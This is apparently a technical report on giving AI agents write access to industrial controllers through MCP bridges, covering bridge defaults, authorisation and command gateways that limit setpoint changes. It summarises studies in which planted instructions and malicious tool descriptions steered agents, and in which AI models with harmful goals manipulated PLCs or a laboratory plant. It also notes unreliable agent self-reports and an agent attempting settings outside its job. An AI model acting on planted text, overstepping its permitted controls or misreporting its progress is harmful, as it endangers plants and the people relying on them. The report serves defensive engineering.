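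        "name": "reactor-agent", "version": "1.0"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

OPCUA-Control first reads the node's current value, 80.0. Because this is a decimal number, the bridge converts the text "75" to 75.0 and writes that to the PLC's server. It then returns "Successfully wrote 75 to node ns=2;i=3", which the runner adds to the model's input. A Modbus bridge works the same way but uses a register number instead of a node identifier.

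The text returned to the model can omit important information. When OPCUA-Control reads a node, the result contains the identifier and the value but no unit, status code or timestamp, so the model can't check how old the reading is. The omission is more serious with the tool for writing several nodes, which writes them one at a time and, if one write fails, stops and returns only that error. If a call increases the feed and then fails to lower the setpoint, the feed stays at the higher rate, but the returned error doesn't confirm that the feed changed.

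### What four bridges allow by default

The table compares OPCUA-Control with three other bridges. The OPC Foundation's *OPC UA MCP Server* is a preview version from September 2026. *OPC-UA MCP Server*, by the independent developer mwieczorkiewicz, has a read-only switch. *Modbus MCP Server*, distributed through the Python Package Index (PyPI), connects agents to Modbus devices. Four bridges are too few to show what is typical.

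| | OPC Foundation | OPCUA-Control | mwieczorkiewicz | Modbus MCP Server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes possible with the default tools | Write values, call methods, change stored history, delete nodes | Write values | Write values | Write registers |
| Default connection to the device | Not given in the package description | Anonymous, unsigned | Anonymous, unsigned | Plain Modbus, which has no login |
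| Stored credentials | Not given in the package description | None | Environment variables or a configuration file | None for the device |
| Check on a written value | None described | Converts it to a number where needed | Checks the data type | Accepts only whole numbers |
| Way to limit the tools | Smaller profiles | None | Read-only switch, off by default | None described |

The OPC Foundation groups its tools into profiles, and the default, "full", covers all the standard OPC UA services. This suits a developer exploring a test server, but the reactor's observer agent only needs to browse and read. If the agent tries to delete a node, a server with correct permissions will refuse, but the server will probably delete it if someone has connected the bridge with an administrator's account. The smaller profiles reduce this risk, though the OPC Foundation doesn't label any of them read-only.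 The Foundation's core library also includes tools for configuration and certificates, so an engineer should check whether an agent could use them to change which servers the bridge trusts.

The OPC Foundation was more cautious with some of the other tools. *OPCFoundation.NetStandard.Opc.Ua.Mcp.Diagnostics* describes tools that can reveal a channel's keys and resend recorded traffic. These stay off until the person setting up the bridge enables them. According to *OPCFoundation.NetStandard.Opc.Ua.Mcp.Robotics*, when a controller refuses a request, the robot tools return the refusal with the exact error and neither retry nor request authority on their own. The model or a person then decides what to do next, and someone can check that decision.

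mwieczorkiewicz's bridge has the most safeguards of the four, but an engineer has to turn most of them on. With the read-only switch on, the bridge hides its write tool and returns an error if a client calls that tool by name anyway. Tools that future versions add will stay unavailable in this mode until the developer has classified them as read-only. The switch affects only this bridge, so an agent that can start a second bridge could still write through that one.

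Another safeguard needs no configuration. If the OPC UA session is lost, the bridge reconnects and retries a read once, but it never retries a write. Instead, it returns an error to the model with the message that the write was not applied. This prevents the bridge from accidentally writing twice, although the model can still issue the call again.

The bridge can also pin the server's certificate, so that it connects only if the server presents that certificate. Without pinning, it accepts the certificate from the unprotected GetEndpoints reply. That leaves it open to a rogue server, the weakness that Erba and colleagues found in many OPC UA libraries. The quick-start instructions also open a public internet tunnel so that Claude can reach a test server. An engineer who replaces the test server with a real PLC should remove the tunnel first.

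The Modbus bridge takes the device's network address as a tool argument. The engineer can set a default address, but the model can supply a different one. In the documentation's example, a boiler and a valve each have their own address, port and unit number. If the model supplied the boiler's details with a command meant for the valve, plain Modbus has no login that would stop the command. Requiring users to log in to the bridge itself is optional.

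None of the four bridges appears to check whether a value is within a safe range, so the server, the PLC or a command gateway has to do this.

Glama's *OPC UA MCP Server*, a fifth bridge, takes the username and password as command-line arguments, which other programs on the same computer can often see. Environment variables and configuration files are safer, but an agent that can also read files or run commands may be able to find the password there. It could then connect to the PLC directly, bypassing the bridge's read-only switch. Running the bridge under a separate operating-system account makes this harder.

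### What reaches the plant's server

When the bridge writes 75 to the reactor's setpoint, most of the facts about where the command came from stay behind:

| Fact about the command | Does the PLC's server receive it? |
|---|---|
| Which installed copy of the bridge sent it | Yes, from the certificate, if the channel is signed |
| Which user account the bridge used | Yes, unless the login is anonymous |
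| Which agent program called the bridge | No, but the bridge receives a name in the tool call |
| Which model and version chose the value | No |
| Which instructions and plant text the model received | No |
| Which person asked for the change | No |

If the plant switches the agent to a different model, the bridge keeps the same certificate and account, so the server detects no change. Yet in Watson and colleagues' tests, the choice of model strongly affected how often planted instructions succeeded.

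The name "reactor-agent" in the tool call also does little to identify the agent. The agent program fills in that field itself, so another program could use the same name, and OPCUA-Control doesn't pass it on to the PLC.

The user's name is often lost even earlier. *Why MCP security is different* points out that MCP doesn't inherently carry user information from the agent program to the bridge. Unless the plant adds a login between the two, the bridge can't tell one person's request from another's.

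### Two people, one bridge

Mara, an operator, is allowed to change the reactor's setpoint, but Ben, a laboratory technician, is only allowed to read it. Both use the same agent, whose bridge logs in to the PLC with an account that has the Write permission.

Ben asks the agent why the last batch was too dark and adds that 75 °C would have been better. The model interprets this as a request and calls the write tool. The server accepts the value because the bridge's account has write permission. If Ben had tried the same change at the operator's screen, the server would have returned Bad_UserAccessDenied.

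This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program with its own privileges uses them for someone who lacks them. Dumbris (2026), in *The Confused Deputy Problem in MCP Authentication*, credits Norm Hardy with first describing it in 1988. Dumbris argues that MCP makes it particularly acute because agents combine calls to several servers, and a bridge that receives a valid token can't tell whether the user intended it for this purpose. The problem can occur without an attack, as it did here, where Ben broke no rule and the bridge and server worked as designed.

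The plant could take away the bridge's Write permission, but then Mara couldn't use the agent to change the setpoint. The plant could instead tell the model to refuse Ben's requests, but the model would need reliable information about who is asking, and it might still make a mistake or follow instructions hidden in text it reads. A simple remedy is to run two bridges, one with a read-only account and one with an account that can write, and give Ben access only to the first. This becomes impractical once the plant has many combinations of rights.

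Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses the term for a narrower case, in which an MCP server uses one fixed identity to reach an outside web service. Once a user has approved that identity, the service may skip the approval screen next time, which an attacker's program can exploit to gain access. The document recommends that the MCP server ask the user to approve each client program separately. As at the reactor, the problem arises because many callers share one identity.

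### An agent inside an engineer's session

An agent may also work without an account of its own. Cyolo's *AI Agents in OT* (2026) describes agents on an engineer's computer that act through programs the engineer has already logged in to. Cyolo, which sells access-control products, calls this "shadow AI access" because the plant may never have approved the agent. Its scenarios are hypothetical. In one, an engineer asks an agent to speed up a laptop, and the agent deletes archived production records from a shared drive.

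The OPC UA role rules that limit the use of a pasted password don't restrict an agent that operates the normal control-room program by clicking and typing. The user, the application and the endpoint all match, so the server grants the full role, and the records show an ordinary change by the engineer.

Engineering software makes this riskier because engineers use it to write the programs that PLCs run. NuGet's *TiaMcpServer 2.0.0* connects agents to a running project in TIA Portal, the Siemens software for programming PLCs. Its 42 tools include ones that export and import program blocks and change tags, the names a program uses for its data. The developer describes the tag changes as guarded, but an agent could still alter a block that the engineer later loads into the PLC.

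Cyolo recommends giving people only the rights they need, separating critical systems on the network and being able to end a session immediately. These measures limit the damage but don't distinguish the agent's actions from the engineer's, and an engineer who programs PLCs needs extensive rights. The plant can also allow only approved programs on engineering computers. NIST advises leaving a PLC's key switch at "Run", which also helps because a changed program can't reach the PLC until somebody turns the key.

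### Logging in to the bridge

The plant can start by giving each agent its own bridge installation, certificate and user account. It can then limit or remove one agent without affecting the others, and it can tell which agent sent a command. It can't tell who asked for the command unless people log in to the bridge.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how they can do so over a network. The rules build on OAuth, a widely used set of standards in which a program presents a limited token instead of a user's password:

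1. Mara's agent program contacts the bridge without a token. The bridge replies with information that leads the program to an authorisation server, which issues tokens, and it may name the permissions required.
2. The program opens a browser, where Mara logs in and approves the access.
3. The authorisation server issues a token for this bridge.
4. The program sends the token with every request, and the bridge checks that the token is valid and meant for it.

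A token can carry permissions called scopes. The plant could define one scope for reading and another for writing setpoints, and give Ben only the read scope. The bridge would then refuse Ben's write with an error naming the missing scope.

Under the MCP rules, a program acting for a user should normally respond to that error by requesting a token with more scopes. If the authorisation server grants such requests automatically, the refusal only delays the write. The server should instead check on every request whether Ben is allowed to change setpoints.

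Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens because requests with a stolen token look legitimate. The protocol's token-based login is optional, however, and doesn't apply to bridges that run on the agent's own computer and exchange messages with it directly. Those bridges should take their credentials from the environment. The OPC Foundation's and mwieczorkiewicz's bridges both run locally by default, so an engineer has to switch them to network operation before the login can apply.

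In a large plant, approving every bridge separately would be tedious. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an extension that lets the company's identity provider decide who may use which bridge. Mara logs in once. The provider checks Mara's groups and roles and issues a signed statement naming Mara. The agent program then exchanges that statement for the bridge's token. When Ben leaves the company, an administrator can withdraw Ben's access to every bridge in one place. A bridge that doesn't check back with the provider may still accept an earlier token until it expires, which is another reason to keep token lifetimes short.

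The extension became stable in June 2026, and both the agent program and the bridge have to support it. The early adopters that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lists are office, design and software services such as Asana, Figma and Supabase. None of them is an industrial bridge. The format of the signed statement and OAuth 2.1, the version that MCP uses, are still drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Plants that build on them now may have to adapt their software later.

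Some agents, such as an observer agent that watches the reactor overnight, work without a person. Another Model Context Protocol extension gives these agents their own login, so the token shows that no person made the request.

### From the bridge to the PLC

Mara's login identifies her to the bridge, but the bridge still has to log in to the PLC. MCP forbids the bridge from passing on Mara's token, partly because the next system's records could then show the wrong source for a request. So the bridge needs a separate token that the PLC's server accepts.

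The IETF already has a standard for this, RFC 8693, which lets a program exchange one token for another that can name both the person and the program acting for that person. MCP doesn't yet specify how bridges should make this exchange. *OAuth in MCP* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that MCP's developers have an open request to add explicit support, and that companies currently improvise.

On the OPC UA side, the bridge can present an issued token when it opens a session. The plant could then tie roles to the combination of Mara's token and the bridge's certificate:

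| Who connects, and how | Role granted | Change to the setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Mara, at the operator's screen | Operator | Allowed |
| Mara, through the agent's bridge | Agent setpoint | Allowed |
| Ben, through the agent's bridge | Basic roles only | Refused |
| The bridge, with no person | Basic roles only | Refused |

The "Agent setpoint" role would require a token from the operators' group and the certificate of the agent's bridge. The plant would exclude the bridge from the Operator role, so Mara couldn't start the cleaning through the agent by mistake. This solves the problem of Mara and Ben with existing OPC UA functions, but only if the server supports issued tokens and the role model. Lusetti found that support for the role model was still limited in June 2025.

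Presenting each person's identity to the OPC UA server also changes how the bridge manages its connections. According to the OPC Foundation, OPC UA authenticates a user once, when the session starts. MCP has treated every request separately since its July 2026 revision. A bridge like OPCUA-Control, which shares one OPC UA connection among all calls, would need a separate session for each person and would have to match each request to the right session.

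Under MCP's security guidance, a bridge that gives callers an identifier for stored data, such as an open session, must not treat possession of that identifier as proof of identity. It should check that the identifier belongs to the user named in the token. Otherwise, Ben's agent could send the identifier of Mara's session and write with Mara's rights.

Separate sessions also take up capacity. If four operators each use three agents, the bridges need 12 sessions, but the server in the OPC Foundation's example can hold only ten. Closing idle sessions and keeping all read-only work on one shared account both help.

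Agents can keep working long after the user's last interaction, as Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*. A refresh token lets the client program obtain new short-lived tokens without another login. If Mara starts a six-hour cooling job two hours before the end of a shift, the agent could keep changing the setpoint in Mara's name for four hours after Mara has gone home. The plant could end Mara's authorisation at the shift change and have the next operator approve the rest of the job.

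Even a token that names both Mara and the agent does not prove that Mara wanted a particular value. If Mara asks for a summary and a planted maintenance note leads the model to change the setpoint, the command carries the same names as one that Mara requested. None of the tokens described here identifies the model version either. A plant could give each combination of model version and standing instructions its own agent account, but it would then have more accounts to maintain.

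### Limiting the bridge itself

The remedies so far depend on the bridge being trustworthy. An MCP server often runs with all the rights of the user who starts it, so a malicious one may be able to read that user's files or contact other machines. It can also manipulate the model through its tool descriptions. The operator of a remote MCP server can change these descriptions at any time, while changing those of a local server usually requires the user to install an update.

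*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents an access-control system for MCP servers. Each server comes with a manifest that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network. The user then approves specific folders, addresses or variables. AgentBound runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that blocks access to everything else, and it doesn't require changes to the server's code.

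Many existing servers have no manifest, so Bühler and colleagues tested whether language models could write one. They collected 296 of the most popular MCP servers. For each server, a smaller model drafted five manifests from the code and documentation, and a larger model combined them into one. About 83% of the combined manifests listed a need for outgoing network access, and 80% listed a need to read environment variables, where many bridges keep their passwords.

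They sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers and report an accuracy of 80.9%. That figure appears to be based on only 21 verdicts, 17 of them acceptances. Four other developers were still discussing their manifests, and 74% never replied. The developers who answered may also have been more interested in security than those who didn't.

A second, larger check compared the generated manifests with ones that two of the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers. The two sets agreed on 787 of 816 entries, or 96.4%. High agreement is easier to reach than it may seem, because most servers obviously don't need things like a camera. Still, 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Of the 29 errors, 23 left out a resource that the server needed. Such an error stops the server from doing part of its job but does not give it too much access.

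Bühler and colleagues tested the container against 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped the attacks involving eight of them and some of the attacks involving a ninth. Among other things, it blocked connections to addresses that a server had secretly substituted for the approved ones, and access to files and system commands that the manifest did not allow. In a separate test, it prevented a server from stealing the private keys that protect a user's remote logins.

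The attacks on the other five stayed within what the manifest allowed. In one, a false tool description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments using a permitted tool. A wrong setpoint would get through in the same way, because the bridge needs the same PLC connection to send correct ones.

AgentBound adds less than a millisecond to typical operations and up to about 0.4 seconds when a server starts, which is little for an agent that takes seconds per step. The tests did not involve industrial bridges, but the method would suit the Modbus bridge because the container could block every address except that of the intended device. Blocking by address cannot separate several Modbus devices behind one gateway, because they share the gateway's network address and differ only in a unit number inside the message, which AgentBound's firewall does not check.

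## What happened when agents were connected to controllers

Researchers have connected agents to industrial equipment to test whether they can do useful work and whether they can cause damage. In a simulated factory, agents completed 246 of 270 production runs. On real PLCs, agents told to cause harm succeeded in 75 of 240 runs, and in a laboratory plant such agents met all eight of the testers' objectives. A legitimate agent has a useful goal, but it also starts with valid access, which the attacking agents had to find for themselves.

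### Running a simulated factory

Köhle and colleagues modelled their simulated factory on a real demonstration line. A six-sided conveyor belt carries plates between six modules. One module dispenses empty plates, two insert wooden blocks, one inspects the product, one removes the blocks from faulty products and one hands good products to a delivery vehicle. The agents reached each module through its own OPC UA server. These servers were also simulated, so no physical machine moved.

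The model was Gemma 4 31B, an open model that ran on a single workstation graphics card, so a plant could run it without an internet connection. The researchers compared three arrangements of agents. In the first, a single agent controlled everything. In the second, an orchestrator agent ran the belt and delegated work to six module agents. In the third, the six module agents sent messages directly to each other. The agents attempted each of nine tasks ten times under each arrangement.

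On the five ordinary tasks, all 150 runs succeeded. These tasks included rebuilding a product that failed inspection and asking a person to refill an empty magazine. With two orders in progress at once, 29 of 30 runs succeeded. Nearly all the failures (23 of 24) came from three tasks with faults that no error message revealed:

| Hidden fault | Single agent | Orchestrator | Module agents only |
|---|---|---|---|
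| All blocks in one assembly module are defective | 10 of 10 solved | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| An assembly module reports success but inserts nothing | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The belt reports success but the plate stays where it is | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

When the blocks were defective, the orchestrator usually kept sending plates back and forth between the same assembly module and the inspector. In those runs it never tried the other assembly module, and the runs timed out after an average of 17.5 minutes. The single agent switched modules every time. When the belt was broken, the single agent did worse because it kept retrying the same move. The orchestrator, which handled only routing and coordination, soon sent the plate around the other way.

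Repeating a failed move does little harm on a conveyor belt, but an agent that expects an immediate result could lower the reactor's setpoint several times before the vessel responds to the first change.

The success rates also don't measure wasted work. Both runs in which the orchestrator overcame the defective blocks count as solved, although it made 258 tool calls in one and 292 in the other for an order that needs 18. On a real line, each unnecessary call would take machine time and might use up material.

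The single agent was faster than both multi-agent arrangements. Averaged over the nine tasks, it took 163 seconds per order, compared with 279 seconds for the orchestrator arrangement and 353 seconds for the module agents. The module agents had to wait for each other's messages and share one graphics card.

Fifty ordinary orders completed without a failure are also a small sample for judging reliability in a factory. If the single agent's true failure rate were 6%, it would still complete 50 orders in a row about one time in 20. At that rate, a factory that makes 20 such products a day could have more than one failed order a day.

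### The software around the factory agents

One program tracked the positions of plates and blocks and added the factory's current state to the model's input at every step. A second program removed tools that made no physical sense at that moment, such as the inspection tool when no plate was in the inspection module.

Köhle and colleagues also tested the single agent without the state information. Its success rate fell from 93% to 88% overall and from 40% to 20% on the broken belt, because the agent could no longer distinguish a belt failure from its own error in tracking the plate.

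The tracker got the plates' positions from the simulator, which always has the correct ones. In a real factory, a belt that falsely reports a completed move could also put the wrong position into the tracker, so the agent would receive the same false information twice. A separate position sensor would help the agent detect the fault.

The researchers report no comparison without the tool filter, so its contribution is unknown. The success rates also don't show how often the model would have attempted something impossible without the filter. Plant operators who copy the agents but not the filter shouldn't expect the same results.

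### Digital twins, MCP and physical machines

A digital twin is software that mirrors a piece of equipment and its current state. In earlier work, Xia and colleagues used twins connected through OPC UA to let agents plan and carry out tasks in a modular production system. Events in the plant prompted the model's next decision. Köhle and colleagues point out that the evaluation scored only single-action predictions and did not cover rerouting around a fault.

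An agent that scores well on single actions can still fail many orders. If it chooses the right action 98% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will complete an 18-step order only about 70% of the time (0.98¹⁸ ≈ 0.70). It can do better by noticing and correcting its mistakes, but only if they are visible in the information it receives.

A 2025 study by Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff used MCP to present manufacturing skills to a model as tools with detailed descriptions. According to Köhle and colleagues, the study dealt with describing the skills, not coordinating agents during production. It is therefore more relevant to finding the right tool than to running a production line.

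Tests on physical equipment are less common. Hofmann and colleagues worked with a spray-coating machine. Zhao and colleagues gave each machine on a physical shop floor its own agent, and the agents negotiated in ordinary language over which machine should take a job. Both Zhao's system and Xia's relied on commercial cloud models, which wouldn't be available on an isolated plant network.

### Agents with orders to cause harm

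*PLCBench* connects agents to real commercial PLCs that control simulated processes. Each PLC receives simulated measurements and sends its commands back to the simulation, so the control loop behaves much as it would in a plant. Because the process is simulated, researchers can create dangerous conditions without endangering anyone.

The experiments used four PLCs, four processes and five families of language models. Each agent had network access to a PLC, a description of the process and a harmful goal, but no list of the PLC's variables. The 240 runs took 118 hours of controller time, or about half an hour each.

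| Stage | Runs that reached it | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Run started | 240 | 100% |
| Agent read a valid value from the PLC | 142 | 59.2% |
| PLC accepted a write to a variable that the process uses | 137 | 57.1% |
| Harmful physical state lasted for the required time | 75 | 31.3% |

Most failed runs ended at one of two points. In 98 runs, the agent never read a value, and in 62 it changed a relevant variable but caused no lasting harm. Only five runs ended between those points. Once an agent could communicate with a PLC, the lack of a variable list rarely stopped it. Agents caused lasting harm at least once with every combination of PLC and process, so no controller in the test was safe just because the models were unfamiliar with it.

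The researchers judged whether the agents succeeded by applying fixed rules to recorded network traffic and to the simulated process. They ignored the agents' claims of success, partly because a model's statements about its progress may be unreliable. Plant operators have the same reason to check a legitimate agent's work against measurements that the agent didn't report.

### Why an accepted write may change nothing

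The effect of an accepted write on the process depends on which variable the agent wrote and what the control program does next. The written value may have no connection to the process, as with a number in the reactor's "proposed setpoint" variable.

The control program may also replace the value an agent writes. Suppose an agent tries to cool the reactor by setting the cooling valve directly to 60%. The PID loop calculates its own valve opening in the next cycle, perhaps 10 milliseconds later, and overwrites the 60%. The agent gets a success message, but the valve barely moves.

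A relevant value may stay in place and still have too little effect. If an agent writes a setpoint of 85 °C and the operator restores 80 °C two minutes later, the temperature may rise by only a degree or so. *PLCBench* therefore distinguishes a warning condition that persists for some time from the full harmful condition, which must last longer.

Among runs in which the agent had changed a relevant variable, giving the agent more information about the process also raised the share that ended in lasting harm, from 44.2% to 64.0%. This is probably because the physical effect appears some time after the write, so an agent with more process readings can adjust its next step if the change isn't working.

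The same kind of information improved the results in the simulated factory. Hiding process readings from the setpoint agent would therefore be a poor defence, because the agent needs them to detect the stuck cooling valve. A plant loses nothing by withholding the readings from an agent that has no work to do on the reactor.

### Booz Allen's laboratory plant

On 6 October 2026, the US consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton published results from an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that represents a factory. It has hundreds of IT and OT devices in separate network zones, including PLCs, operator screens, a SCADA system, a motor and a robotic arm. Some of the equipment could physically move, unlike the equipment in the other attack tests.

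Booz Allen used two advanced models that it declined to name, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), which cites The Register for this detail. InfoCom says the models had network ranges and general guidance, while Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* mentions only the network ranges. Both articles say the models had no source code or engineering documents.

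The models met all eight objectives. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that one run took just over 16 minutes to get from a perimeter breach to the industrial control network. In another test, a model found the robotic arm and moved it within minutes.

The models also recovered from mistakes. In the SCADA test, a model's first change to an operator screen had no visible effect. The model worked out that it had changed the wrong version, and on a later attempt it took over the display in the control room.

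Help Net Security reports that the models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, as a skilled engineer could have done. The models mainly saved time, because one run combined work that used to take several specialists days.

A person had to approve every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect. This kept the laboratory safe but did not test human approval as a defence. The approvers wanted to find out what the models could do, so they had a reason to say yes that a real plant operator would not have.

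The models also had to flag safety-critical equipment. One model correctly flagged a protective relay, a device that cuts the power when it detects an electrical fault. It also worked out a possible way to take control of the relay. A model can therefore identify a device as safety-critical and still include it in an attack plan.

Booz Allen's result of all eight objectives met can't be compared directly with the 31.3% in *PLCBench*, because *PLCBench* counted runs, and a model that fails several runs can still meet an objective eventually. The models, targets and amount of human guidance also differed. *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, points out that Booz Allen chose both the objectives and the environment, and that other researchers would need to repeat the tests to show how widely the results apply. Booz Allen also calls the results preliminary.

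In May 2026, the industrial security company Dragos reported a case outside the laboratory, according to Help Net Security. An intruder had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to attack several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a management interface at a water utility as a possible way into the utility's control systems, but Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached them.

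### Which defences held

Firewalls, separate network zones and security software on computers slowed the models, blocked some actions or flagged unusual activity. One controller initially rejected a stop command. In one run, a local-control setting on a motor prevented the model from starting it remotely. But the models often changed their method or found another route.

The local-control setting is the most interesting of these defences for a plant with a legitimate agent. Like the key switch on a PLC, it blocks remote commands whatever login or software they come from. A plant could use local control for any equipment that the agent never needs. This would protect that equipment from the agent's mistakes and from attackers, provided that nobody can change the setting over the network.

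InfoCom reports that the models became harder to notice when they used the devices' own protocols and connections that the plant already trusted. A legitimate agent uses such connections all the time, so a harmful command from it may be hard to tell from ordinary traffic in network monitoring. Booz Allen recommends monitoring changes to controllers and industrial functions as well, and keeping tested backups of control programs and settings. These backups would also help a plant recover from an agent's error.

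### One gateway, fourteen devices

In the SCADA test, the model found a gateway with live, authenticated sessions to 14 OT devices, including every PLC the model had identified. A SCADA gateway needs such sessions to collect readings and pass on operators' commands, so the sessions themselves weren't a fault.

The devices authenticate the gateway, not whatever controls it, so a program that takes over the gateway inherits all 14 logins without needing any device's password. Signed connections would not help, because the gateway would sign the intruder's commands too.

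A plant can create the same problem by choosing to connect an agent through its existing SCADA gateway, which is convenient because the gateway already has access to everything. If the setpoint agent needs only the reactor's PLC, the other 13 sessions just increase the damage it could do. If a planted note or a wrong identifier directs the agent to another machine, that machine will accept the command. A separate bridge with its own account on the reactor's PLC avoids this.

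The gateway also supplies data to the operators' screens. The model pointed out that someone who controlled the gateway could send commands to the controllers and show operators false information at the same time. Eurasia Review stresses that the model inferred this and that the tests did not show an operator being deceived by false measurements. Still, a screen that gets its data through the agent's gateway is a weak check on the agent. A gauge on the vessel or a safety system with its own sensors doesn't depend on that gateway.

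### An agent that starts with valid access

The 31.3% success rate in *PLCBench* includes 98 runs in which the agent never read a value. The reactor's setpoint agent can already read values, because its bridge logs in for it and engineers have named the variables. For a misled agent with write access, a closer comparison is the 137 runs in which the agent reached a relevant variable, of which 75 (55%) ended in lasting harm.

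Even this comparison is rough, because the benchmark's agents pursued a harmful goal throughout the run, while a planted maintenance note may affect only one decision by an agent that otherwise follows the operator's instructions. The setpoint agent may also be limited to one variable with a range of 70 to 82 °C, which leaves it far fewer ways to cause harm.

This 55% and Watson and colleagues' success rate for planted instructions come from experiments that used different models and tasks, so multiplying them would not give the risk that a planted note causes physical harm.

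An unintentional error can cause lasting harm more easily than one might infer from the benchmark. The control loop overwrites a wrong valve position but keeps applying a wrong setpoint until someone changes it, so dropping a minus sign from a setpoint is enough to cause such harm.

Simulated processes are good for testing such cases because researchers can repeat them many times, but simulations leave out some conditions that confuse agents. Köhle and colleagues say a physical factory would add sensor noise and communication delays. Booz Allen's laboratory had real devices, but its testers were attacking the plant and had no production to keep running, so they couldn't find out how an agent behaves when a sensor slowly drifts during an ordinary batch.

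A more direct test would give a legitimate agent an ordinary job, its normal permissions and a real PLC. Researchers would add faulty sensors and planted notes, and judge the agent by the temperature in the vessel. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one order in 1,000 fails, the agent would have to complete about 3,000 orders without a failure, which would take less than six days at the single factory agent's average of 163 seconds per order.

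## Checking, approving and stopping an agent's commands

An agent with a valid login and a write permission can still send the reactor a wrong setpoint, and none of the four bridges compared earlier appears to check whether a value is safe. A command gateway fills this gap by checking each command outside the agent and then forwarding or refusing it. The plant can also require a person's approval for riskier commands, and it needs a way to stop an agent that has already started an operation.

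### A rule for the reactor's setpoint

The gateway compares the requested setpoint v with the current setpoint s. It also keeps D, the total of the agent's changes in the last ten minutes, counting increases and decreases alike. One possible rule is:

```
allow v if   the agent's role permits the write
       and   70 ≤ v ≤ 82
       and   |v − s| ≤ 1
       and   D + |v − s| ≤ 2
       and   the reactor is in its reaction phase, with the cooling pump running
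```

Suppose the setpoint is 80 °C at 10:00 and the agent has made no recent changes.

| Time | Requested setpoint | Gateway's answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 85 °C | Refuse | Above 82 °C |
| 10:00 | 75 °C | Refuse | 5 °C in one step |
| 10:00 | 79 °C | Allow | All conditions hold |
| 10:01 | 78 °C | Allow | 2 °C in ten minutes |
| 10:02 | 77 °C | Refuse | Would make 3 °C in ten minutes |
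| 10:12 | 77 °C | Allow | The earlier changes no longer count |
| 13:00 | 76 °C | Refuse | Cleaning has started |

An operator's order for 75 °C now takes five steps and a little over 20 minutes. This adds little burden, because the vessel needs minutes to cool anyway and ordinary code in the bridge can split the order into steps.

OPC UA roles can enforce the first line of the rule. The other lines need numbers or process data, which the gateway has to read directly from the PLC. If it relied on the agent's report that the pump is running, an agent that was wrong about the pump could get a command past the check. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists fresh measurements, feasible corrections and a fallback among the requirements for such a filter. The gateway should therefore refuse the write if the temperature reading is marked "uncertain".

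*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) points out that most guardrails for language models only detect unsafe actions and don't specify what should happen instead. Refusing a setpoint change is usually harmless because the PLC keeps the old value, but it can do harm if that value has become wrong. For example, if the cooling is failing and the agent requests a cut of 5 °C, a refusal leaves the reactor's setpoint at 80 °C, so the gateway should also alert the operator.

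A fixed step limit also treats a cool reactor and a hot one alike. A control barrier function, a method from control theory that *Physical AI* describes, limits how quickly a process may approach an unsafe state. For a reactor with an alarm at 90 °C, the condition could be:

rate of heating ≤ k · (90 − temperature)

With k at 0.1 per minute, the vessel is allowed to heat by up to 1 °C per minute at 80 °C, but by only 0.2 °C per minute at 88 °C. To apply this limit, the gateway needs a model that predicts how fast the vessel will heat at a given setpoint, and errors in that model weaken the check.

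The rule can run on a separate computer or in the PLC. Control Design notes that the PLC can validate values from an AI before acting on them. An engineer could write a method "ChangeSetpoint" that does this and give the agent permission to call it, but not to write the setpoint variable. According to the OPC Foundation's *5.12.2 Call*, a server can reject a method argument as out of range and report which one it was. A check inside the PLC is also harder to bypass, because if the gateway is a separate computer, the firewall has to block every other path from the agent to the PLC.

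### A drift of small steps

Each request in the table must meet the same five conditions, but an agent can meet them every time and still move the setpoint a long way. Suppose the agent concludes from every new reading that the batch is slightly too dark and lowers the setpoint by 1 °C every ten minutes. Every step is small, slow and within the range, but after 90 minutes the setpoint has dropped from 80 to 70 °C. At that temperature the reaction is slow and unreacted material builds up in the vessel. A later increase in temperature could make it all react at once.

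A cumulative limit catches this. If p is the last setpoint that a person entered, the gateway adds one more condition:

|v − p| ≤ 5

The first five steps still pass and take the setpoint to 75 °C. The sixth would lower it to 74 °C, 6 °C below the operator's 80 °C, so the gateway refuses it. The same condition stops an agent from carrying out "lower by 5 degrees" twice.

The gateway must take p from the operator's screen. If the agent could report that "the operator has confirmed 75 °C", it could reset the limit and start again. The gateway must also keep the value when it restarts and when the agent logs in again.

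This limit misses an agent that moves the value back and forth between 79 and 80 °C all day, because the value never gets far from p. A cap on the total change per hour would catch that.

### What gateways have stopped

In the test most similar to the reactor case, Joo and Kim (2026, *Narrow and Deep*) let agents change setpoints on a real test plant in Korea that supplies very dry air of the kind industrial dry rooms need. Every command went through one piece of software, which checked whether the run allowed that setpoint, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently written to the plant. The software then limited the step size, hourly change and cumulative change, and enforced a waiting time between changes. After writing a value, it read the value back.

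In 14 runs the agents sent 61 commands to this layer, which refused 25:

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Setpoint not allowed in this run | 15 |
| Cumulative limit | 9 |
| Step too large | 1 |

The agents still brought the temperature or humidity into the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. Some of the refusals occurred because the test made the agents find out by trial which setpoint they could change. In 11 of the 15 cases they tried the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's own documentation recommends adjusting together with the permitted one. Knowing a plant well can therefore lead an agent to try to adjust equipment outside its job. Nobody knows how many of the 25 commands would have done damage. The runs did not test the check for a recent change by a person, because nobody else wrote to the plant.

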